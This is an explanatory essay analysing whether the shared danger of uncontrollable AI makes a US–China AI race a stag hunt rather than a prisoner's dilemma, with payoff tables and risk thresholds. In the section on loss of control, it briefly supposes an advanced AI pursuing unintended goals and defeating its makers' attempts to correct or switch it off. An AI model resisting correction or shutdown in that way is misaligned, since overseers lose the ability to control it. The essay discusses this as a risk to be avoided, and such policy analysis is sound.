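# Whether a shared risk of catastrophe turns an AI arms race into an assurance game

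## The two games and the claim about AI

An AI arms race is a contest in which states or companies hurry to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. Writers often describe it with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they mostly use two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma, each rival prefers to hold back if the other also holds back.

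In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival wants to cheat on any agreement to slow down, so they need a reason to keep it that lies outside the single choice, such as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings. Rivals in a stag hunt want to keep the agreement and mostly need to be sure that the others will too. Several writers now argue that the danger of an advanced AI system escaping human control and ruining everybody turns the AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

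### Four outcomes in two orders

Take two rivals with two choices each. Restraint means holding back from developing the most dangerous AI, and racing means pressing on as fast as possible. For each side there are then four possible outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for what each is worth to that side, counting everything it cares about:

- R ("reward"): both sides hold back.
- T ("temptation"): this side races while the rival holds back.
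- S ("sucker"): this side holds back while the rival races.
- P ("punishment"): both sides race.

A side's best reply is the choice that leaves it better off, given what its rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes from best to worst are T, R, P and S. The table below scores them from 4 to 1, with the row side's score first in each cell.

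| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a side gets 4 for racing and 3 for holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 for racing and 1 for holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the game's only equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with such a game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess.

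For a stag hunt, swap the top two outcomes and leave the rest alone, so that the order is R, T, P, S.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3, but racing is still the best reply to racing, with a payoff of 2 rather than 1. The game therefore has two equilibria. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

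The swap also changes what a player needs to know. In a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each side can work out its move from its own payoffs without a thought for the other's intentions. In a stag hunt it has to guess at those intentions, and a side that guesses wrong ends up with S. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the stag hunt a little more loosely, asking only that R beat both T and P and that both of those beat S. The looser version lets T and P tie.)

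Three other games come up in the debate. In deadlock, each side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no bargain to strike. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, so each wants to hold back if the other races, but to race if the other holds back. In harmony, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement.

### Rousseau's hunters and Jervis's states

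The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754). A group of men set out to trap a stag. If they all cooperate, they all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less than venison, and the others get nothing.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the story to arms races. Trapping the stag stands for mutual disarmament, and chasing a rabbit while the others stay put stands for staying heavily armed when everyone else has disarmed. All the men chasing rabbits stands for an arms race with a high risk of war, and the man left waiting for the stag stands for a disarmed state among armed ones.

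Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might fear that a companion will abandon his own first choice. The companion might not understand the situation, might chase a rabbit on impulse, or might himself doubt a third member of the party. Voicing suspicion makes the problem worse, because it makes the speaker look more likely to leave and so gives the others more reason to leave first. People can therefore fail to get an outcome even when they all want it and know that the others do too.

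Jervis also found a case of officials ranking outcomes in much this way. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. He never mentioned R, the case in which neither would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

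States have troubles that hunters do not. A government content with things as they are may become discontented later, and it cannot bind its successors. With no world authority to guarantee supplies in wartime, even a contented state may reach for resources or territory abroad. And many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma of Jervis's title. (Much then depends, he goes on to argue, on whether defence is easier than attack and whether outsiders can tell one from the other.)

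Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when mutual restraint is more rewarding or being exploited is less harmful, when there is less to gain from cheating or mutual racing is more harmful, and when each side expects more cooperation from the other. Fear of an uncontrollable AI would make both racing alone and mutual racing look worse. But it would also make being exploited look worse, because a state that holds back can still be destroyed by its rival's accident.

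Jervis thought the pain of exploitation drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence, while a fragile one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough margin to live with a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. People who argue about AI today often disagree about the same thing, namely how bad S would be.

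### Loss of control, and who is playing

Loss of control means that an advanced AI system escapes human direction, with catastrophic results for both rivals. Engineers train such a system rather than writing it line by line, and then test how it behaves, which leaves them unsure what it would pursue once it was more capable than the people supervising it. If it pursued something its makers never intended, and could defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off, nobody could undo the mistake. An enemy's AI weapon that works properly harms the enemy's targets, but a system that no one controls could also harm the country that built it.

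*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the AI race to the making of the atomic bomb. At one point there was serious fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, but calculations showed that the chance was small. If it had been large enough, the post argues, deciding whether to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt, because no government could want to win a race to that outcome.

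The two players are usually the United States and China, because their companies are "far and away" the leaders in frontier AI, the most capable current systems, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' upcoming meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

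A two-player model is a simplification that makes restraint look more likely than it is. Rival companies within one country can be in the same position toward each other as the two governments, and other states may join the race later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes stag hunts with many players in which a single defector spoils the outcome for everyone, as one polluter can spoil a lake. If each of the other players is as likely to defect as not, only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

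### The claim as a chain of premises

The claim that shared danger makes the AI race a stag hunt, and that the rivals could therefore agree to hold back, is really several claims:

1. *The danger is shared.* An AI system that escaped control in one country would ruin both, whoever built it.
2. *The rivals fear it enough.* The risk must weigh more with them than the prize for racing alone, so that R rises above T. How much risk that takes depends on how they value victory and catastrophe.
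3. *Each trusts the other enough.* P is still better than S, so a government that expects its rival to race will race too.
4. *Both see the danger.* One frightened government is too few. If the other still ranks T first, it will race regardless, and the frightened one, knowing this, will race as well.
5. *Breaches show in time.* A government that learns of secret work only after its rival has pulled ahead has learned too late to respond.
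6. *Outsiders can tell permitted work from forbidden work.* An inspector who cannot distinguish safety research from the development of a more dangerous system can neither confirm that a rival is keeping its word nor catch it breaking it.

"Trust" here means confidence, which can come from goodwill or from other sources. Shlomit Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes replacing goodwill with a pact that has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

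Whether the danger is shared, and whether both sides see and fear it, determines which game the rivals are playing. Trust, detection and the ability to distinguish kinds of work mostly determine whether rivals already in a stag hunt reach the better of its two equilibria. Someone can therefore accept that the AI race is a stag hunt and still expect everybody to race.

### Who holds which reading

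Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much-quoted case against a safety treaty in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He warns of self-destruction and wants the United States to have a lead long enough to use some of it for safety. But he argues that governments that believe in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) enough to fear it will also believe that a lag of months could leave them behind for good. "Breakout", a crash programme in defiance of the treaty, would be too easy and too tempting. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so that a side that cheated by building some more would gain little. Disarmament to very low levels, or during rapid technological change, lacks that protection against cheating.

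*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length the commentator Hunter Ash, who contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and deter attack by threatening to retaliate, without ever using them. But if the fear of losing control is right, building superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with when its rival succeeds, so Ash concludes that holding back would be justified only if the feared risk were very high.

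Neither man uses the words "prisoner's dilemma" in these passages; the post supplies the label. Others apply it themselves. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, says that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, where both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the term in their title. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the board.)

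Capri's motive, fear of falling victim to the other side, is the preference for P over S, which is present in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In Jervis's terms, the prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive incentive to defect to this defensive one, so a side would race even if it knew its rival was holding back. Aschenbrenner conflates the two when he writes of the incentive to race ahead "and the fear that others will act on this incentive", but only the incentive distinguishes the games. Much of what is presented as the prisoner's dilemma reading describes fear, and fits a stag hunt in which trust has failed equally well.

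The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* does supply the offensive motive. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is even more afraid of the other getting it first. It argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy, so the rational move is to ignore the risk and treat it as a fixed condition of the game. However, a government can leave this risk out of its calculations only if the risk would be just as large were that government to hold back. That is hard to believe when its rival is also holding back.

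Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) take the other side. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, which the legal and security site Just Security published in November, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. That could not be true in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where restraint is never a best reply. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

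Others reach similar conclusions, but with more conditions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma when the feared risk is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether they hold today. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Philip Root (2026) extends a model of the AGI race to include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

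### A different stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to a stag hunt for reasons other than loss of control. They describe a race as competition over something that only one party can enjoy. But many people can use an AI model at once, even if its owner can exclude some of them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases models that anyone can run. Babic and Wong think competition over such goods resembles a stag hunt because countries gain more by cooperating on trade, policy and governance than by working alone. The dangers they discuss are mainly mistakes caused by mistrust, such as an escalating spiral after one side overestimates the threat from the other, or the reckless use of AI in a conflict. The stag stands partly for avoiding such mistakes and partly for the gains from commercial AI.

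Babic and Wong's argument depends very little on the feared loss of control. They could be right even if no AI system ever escaped its makers. Their argument would be weakened if superintelligence gave the first country to build it lasting dominance, since the prize would then belong to one party. The loss-of-control argument can allow for such a prize, provided the fear outweighs it, but it fails if the fear is groundless. The two arguments can also lead to different policies. Babic and Wong complain that critics of chip sales to China overlook the benefits to American households and the leverage that the United States gains from the world's dependence on its technology. A government worried about loss of control would first want to know what the buyers planned to train on the chips.

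## When a danger to both rivals changes what each should do

A catastrophe that would ruin both rivals gives a government reason to hold back only to the extent that its own racing adds to the risk. How much it adds depends on what the other side does.

### The risk that a side adds

Suppose two governments both put the chance of catastrophe (the feared risk, or p) at 10% if anyone races to build advanced AI, and at zero if nobody does. A government whose rival is holding back can keep the risk at zero by holding back too, so the full 10 points count against racing. But if its rival is racing and will carry on regardless, it faces a 10% risk whether it races or not. Because the risk is the same either way, its choice depends only on who wins if there is no catastrophe, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

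Somebody is racing in T, S and P, so a danger of this kind lowers all three by the same amount and leaves R unchanged. If the scores in the prisoner's dilemma are amounts rather than rankings, with T at 4, R at 3, P at 2 and S at 1, a danger that subtracts 2 leaves R at 3, T at 2, P at 0 and S at −1, which is the order of a stag hunt. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, so mutual restraint is stable. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because S and P fell by the same amount.

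In practice, a second racer probably adds some danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing means giving up some safety for speed. If racing doubles the pace of development, they point out, researchers have half as much time to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next arrives. If joining the race raised the risk from 10% to 15%, those 5 percentage points would count against joining. If the added risk were large enough, P would fall below S, and a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The game would then be chicken or harmony. The game is a stag hunt only if the danger grows a lot when one side starts racing and only a little when the other joins in.

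### The assumption behind the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They think anyone calling for an American crash programme has to make two assumptions, and they argue that if those assumptions hold, the programme is extremely dangerous.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every state without it. For this to happen, the advantage has to come in a sudden leap, because gradual improvement would let rivals keep up with projects of their own, or see what was coming and stop it. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The other assumption is that governments are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care above all about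 their own survival. Scholars of international relations call this last part defensive realism. A government that didn't understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk from loss of control is much higher if the military assumption is true than if it is false, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. The harm would be greater, since a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. Loss of control would also be more likely. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to outclass every other advanced AI system as well as today's armies, which suggests very fast progress, perhaps with AI speeding up AI research. Methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to find new ones. A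 race would also draw resources away from that search.

A leader might gain a military advantage without fast progress, through slow and steady gains. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because rivals would see the lead growing and would attack the project or steal from it, and because slow advances tend to spread across borders.

The same assumption raises the risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent for good might strike data centres or chip factories before the project could succeed, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which racing carries little risk of this: the rival fails to grasp what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. But a rival that hasn't grasped what superintelligence means isn't racing, a project that size would be very hard to hide, and a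 rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, which leaves the front-runner no time to spare for safety. If China can steal the project's results, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

Even a superintelligence that stayed under control could wreck the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign rivals, and a coup would become far more likely. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that advocates of racing want to protect. Unlike loss of control, this danger does not cancel out when a government compares racing with holding back, because a government can avoid being overthrown by its own AI project by not having one, whatever its rival does. The risk of preventive war also depends partly on a country's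 own decision to race, since a country without such a project offers no such target.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if these dangers are more than negligible, the United States and China would each hold back if they believed that the other would, as in any stag hunt. (The payoff table in their paper seems to have two entries the wrong way round. On its face it makes restraint the better choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts the definition in their text.)

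A small risk is enough for this conclusion only because Katzke and Futerman assume that states care only about survival. Such a state has little to gain by racing alone against a rival that poses no threat, so even a slight danger puts R above T. A state that wants superiority has to weigh the danger against the benefits of winning. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Even a purely defensive government might want to win so that it never again had to rely on a rival's restraint.

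### Ten per cent against twenty

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that puts survival first risks extinction. The United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control the system, leaving a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China's system would either escape control or leave China dominant, and the American government considers these equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance.

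The same government would hold back if it thought the chance of China building the technology was below 10%. An agreement that cut that chance from 20% to 5% would be enough, even if the technology remained just as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman can therefore accept that fear of extinction may not stop a state and still argue for cooperation.

The result depends heavily on treating domination as equally bad as extinction. Suppose that China still has a 20% chance of building, and that its system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States holds back, it faces a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. If it builds, it faces a 10% chance of extinction. Building therefore adds 8 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 18 points of domination risk, which is a good trade only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination.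 A government that thought extinction three times as bad as domination would hold back.

People have disagreed sharply about whether it is better to lose to a rival than to risk a catastrophe for everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who reason that way about AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that warning to support their view that a race could lead otherwise responsible governments to cut corners.

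The example also assumes that victory has no value beyond safety. If the benefit of winning safely were even a twentieth as large as the harm of extinction, the United States would hold back only if China's chance of building were below 5.5%, rather than 10%.

### A race already under way

The "suicide region" in which the Lowy Institute's article placed Washington and Beijing comes from a formal model in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper adapts the economics of companies racing to invest in a new technology, where the chance of an expensive mistake is normally a reason to wait. Tan argues that this chance is no longer a reason to wait when the mistake would hurt everybody equally.

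Whichever side deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the value of catastrophe (a negative number) and I the cost of the investment. Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so the follower gets nothing even if all goes well:

- Leader: (1 − p)W + pD − I
- Follower: pD

The expected harm, pD, is the same for leading and following, so it cancels out of the difference between their payoffs. Leading is better than following by (1 − p)W − I, however bad D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

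If the feared risk of catastrophe is 20%, the prize is worth 100, the investment is 10 and the catastrophe is worth −1,000, then leading is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and following is worth −200. Leading is better by 70. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the figures become −1,930 and −2,000, and leading is still better by 70.

With these numbers, leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it is better than having no AGI at all only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. The range between those values is the suicide region, where rivals rationally deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the lower edge stays at 12.5 and the upper edge rises to 2,512.5, so a greater danger widens the region.

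Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither side deploys, which is worth 0. Inside the suicide region, that is better than leading, which is worth −130 (T), or following, which is worth −200 (S). If both sides rush and a coin toss decides who leads, each can expect −165 (P). With 0 as the payoff when both wait (R), the payoffs have the order of a stag hunt. The equations describe a stag hunt in which each side has already concluded that the other will deploy. They don't show that a side would deploy if it were certain its rival would wait.

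Tan states this assumption openly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model at RAND, in which a large enough risk makes cooperation stable, covers the choice before a race begins. Tan's rivals are already racing, and each treats the other's acceleration as the default. Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons also depends on this assumption. In a nuclear stand-off, a side that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, whereas in Tan's race a side that waits still faces its rival's AI and all the risk that comes with it. But if the rival would also wait, waiting is as safe as in the nuclear case.

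Tan therefore disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether the rival's racing is already settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no state is in that position. Racing gives the rival more reason to race and makes mutual restraint look hopeless, while holding back keeps open the chance of winning the rival over with offers of cooperation, or perhaps of deterring it. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state races, but has only a 50% chance of racing if the state holds back. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% whenever anyone races, the state faces a 10% risk if it races and a 5% risk if it holds back, so half of the harm no longer cancels out when it compares the two choices.

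This reply is weaker when the rival is close to finishing, because there is then little time for restraint to change the rival's mind. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI had begun. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought it far from clear that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they feared that American talk of a race could start one.

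The harm also fails to cancel if a side thinks its own system would be safer, but then the harm becomes a reason to race. With the same numbers, suppose a government puts the risk at 20% if it deploys first and at 25% if its rival does. Following is now worth −250, so leading is better by 120 rather than 70. Tan calls the extra 50 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, reaching 500 if the catastrophe is ten times worse, so those who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But it gives nobody a reason to deploy against a rival they trust to wait, because leading is still worth −130 and mutual waiting is worth 0.

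Tan predicts that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster that most people survive) would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make D look worse. That follows if each rival expects the other to race regardless. But a government that had slightly preferred racing alone to mutual restraint might change its mind after such a disaster, and would then want to keep an agreement it would otherwise have broken.

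Tan instead recommends changing the terms that do not cancel. A penalty on the leader alone, such as a bond it forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, appears in only one of the two payoffs. The full penalty would have to be twice each side's loss from global ruin. Tan admits nobody could post a bond that large, though a smaller one would still help. Sharing the prize makes second place bearable. In the example above, the follower would need almost 44% of the winnings before a side stopped preferring to lead.

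### Caring about the lead itself

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma for another reason. They assume that states value being ahead more than being safe, because defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger and an AI system drifting from human aims is a more distant one. Each state's score, U, then depends on two things:

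U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The symbol ψ (psi) stands for how much a state minds its rival's strength. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that pauses for safety lowers its own score whatever its rival does. So neither state pauses, and both cut safety to the minimum.

This formula has no term for catastrophe, and adding one can change the game. If a state's capability is 10 when it races and 8 when it holds back, and ψ is 1.5, then T is −2, R is −4, P is −5 and S is −7, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 3 for the shared danger whenever either state races lowers T to −5, P to −8 and S to −10 but leaves R at −4, which makes the game a stag hunt. Even bitter rivals can therefore be in a stag hunt, as long as they take the danger into account and it is large enough.

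Even without the danger, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1, meaning that each state minds a gain in its rival's capability more than it values an equal gain in its own. If ψ is 0.5, for example, mutual racing is worth 5 to each side and mutual restraint only 4, which is deadlock. When Catalini and colleagues say that competition leaves safety too low, they mean lower than would be best for the world.

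States have reasons to care about relative power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attribute this concern to the lack of a central authority in a world where threats can appear without warning and no state can count on help. But on their account, strength matters because it keeps a state safe, and a government that wants strength for that reason has no good reason to ignore the risk of its own destruction. It may still give priority to the threat from its rival. Katzke and Futerman agree with the scholar Nathan Sears that a threat to humanity's existence is by extension a threat to every nation's, but they point out that a state may think its rival is the more likely threat.

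### Doubts about the prize

Tan, like Katzke and Futerman, assumes that the winner would dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure, and their own argument for moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt relies heavily on their doubts. They start with the payoffs as an advocate of racing sees them and revise them one at a time. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

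| What they take into account | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone no better than mutual restraint |
| The gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The dangers, which include misuse, preventive war and loss of control, do not change the game in the second row. They lower the payoff from mutual racing (P) but not the payoff from racing alone (T). However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply them only to P. A state racing alone could also lose control of its AI, and counting that risk would lower T too. If the danger were large enough, it would produce a stag hunt even without doubts about the prize.

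Their doubts begin with the size of the lead. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were a generation behind. Military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which AI cannot supply while robotics lags. A big lead may also be hard to gain. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its own models on the outputs of the leader's.

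Rivals can also reduce the leader's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable states. A state that could steal the leader's models would not stay far behind if it had the skill to run and improve them. Rivals unable to steal the models might instead sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

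The best reply is that AI systems might improve AI so quickly that nobody could respond before the leader was out of reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a state has a decisive advantage only if somebody in it still controls the AI. They don't consider any of this conclusive, and they accept that AI might help companies secure their models. Specialists remain divided. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, but they add that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to strike in a crisis.

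A smaller prize makes mutual restraint easier, because each rival gains less by racing alone and has less to fear from holding back while the other races. But it also removes part of Katzke and Futerman's case, because they inferred a severe and likely loss of control from the same decisive advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. An advocate of racing has to answer both arguments, since the prize is either dangerous to win or worth less. However, someone defending the stag hunt cannot combine the danger of an AI that could defeat a superpower with the modest prize of one that could not. An AI too weak to defeat a superpower might still kill a great many people in both countries, but that claim would need evidence that does not depend on assuming a decisive advantage.

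## How large the feared risk must be

A government that is sure its rival is holding back can hold back too and get R, or race alone and get T. The risk threshold is the level of feared risk at which the two options are worth the same to it. The government would cheat on an agreement if the risk it feared were below the threshold, and keep the agreement if it were above. Calculations of the threshold differ widely, partly because researchers value victory and catastrophe differently and partly because they mean different things by restraint.

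### When restraint means not building

The August 2026 LessWrong post against the prisoner's dilemma reading has the simplest calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, the world goes on as it is, which the post scores as 0. A side that builds alone is certain to finish first, but its system may then escape control and ruin everybody. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. Write L for the value of losing to a rival who stays in control. W (a safe win), D (catastrophe) and p keep their earlier meanings, so the payoffs are:

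- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

Restraint is the best reply to restraint when R is greater than T. D is negative, so it helps to write |D| for its size. Rearranging gives:

p > W / (W + |D|)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of |D|, how bad catastrophe is, to W, how good winning is. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Hunter Ash argued that the feared risk would need to be well above 50%, but this is true only for someone who values winning more than they fear catastrophe. The post calls a ratio of nine fairly conservative, since catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction, and calls 99 plausible.

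If W is 100, L is −100 and D is −900, the threshold is 10%. At a feared risk of 5%, racing alone is worth 95 − 45 = 50, which is more than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing alone is worth 80 − 180 = −100, mutual racing −180 and holding back alone −260, so the game is a stag hunt.

The threshold does not depend on L, the payoff from losing. If losing were ten times worse, at −1,000, then at a feared risk of 20%, S would fall from −260 to −980 and P from −180 to −540. R and T, the payoffs when the rival holds back, would not change, because a side can lose only to a rival that races. The threshold depends only on R and T, so a side that dreaded losing more would be hurt more by misplaced trust but would not need a higher feared risk to keep an agreement.

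L does affect which game is being played well below the threshold. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, mutual racing is worth more than mutual restraint at any feared risk below about 2.7%, so the game is deadlock. Between 2.7% and 10%, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

The 10% threshold also depends on scoring mutual restraint as 0. The general formula is (W − R) / (W + |D|), so the threshold rises as R falls. If the world would deteriorate without advanced AI, so that R is −50, the threshold rises to 15%. Cures and economic growth that waiting would forgo also raise the threshold, but they belong in W, and subtracting them from R as well would count them twice. If they raise W to 150, the threshold is about 14%. But restraint may only postpone the technology until it is safer. If that prospect raises R to 40, the threshold falls from 10% to 6%.

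With these assumptions, the game stays a stag hunt up to a feared risk of 100%, because a second racer adds no danger. In the discussion under the post, its writer accepts that this changes if the loser's system could also escape. If each racer's system has the same, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, then with the original values the game is a stag hunt only when that chance is between 10% and 11%. Above 11%, holding back is the best choice even against a racing rival, so the game becomes harmony. A worse payoff for losing doesn't change where the stag hunt begins, but it can greatly raise the risk at which it ends. If losing is worth −500 instead of −100, the stag hunt lasts until 43%.

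### When restraint means going slower

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, nobody stops. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some safety for speed, and one of them is certain to develop AGI either way. The model has four quantities:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, since the second country can still adopt what the first has made.
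- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first against an accelerating rival. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It is an average that already reflects how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

Countries that move at the same pace have an even chance of finishing first. Going slowly together is therefore worth (A + B)/2, and accelerating alone is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Restraint is the best reply to restraint when:

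c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The first bracket is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first, and the second is how much better it is to finish first than second. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the threshold is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With c at 20, accelerating alone is worth 64 and mutual restraint is worth 60, so each country would cheat. With c at 30, accelerating alone is worth only 54, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so an agreement to go slowly would hold.

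Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, because mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium. Against a rival that is accelerating, the shared cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so no cost, however high, gives a country a reason to slow down alone. (They also analyse a version in which the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, where short-term profits matter too.)

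If catastrophe is again worth −900 and c is its probability times 900, the threshold of c = 24 corresponds to a feared risk of 2.7%, against 10% in the LessWrong model. The threshold is lower because a country that holds back gives up much less. It still has an even chance of finishing first, and it gets something if it finishes second.

How bad it is to lose matters in this model. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the arithmetic also works with a negative B, for a country that expects to be dominated if it loses. If B is −100, the threshold rises from 24 to 60, or a feared risk of 6.7%. Neither side can lose while both obey a ban on building, but under an agreement to go carefully, either side can lose even if both comply, and cheating makes that less likely. Governments that dread defeat might therefore find a ban easier to keep.

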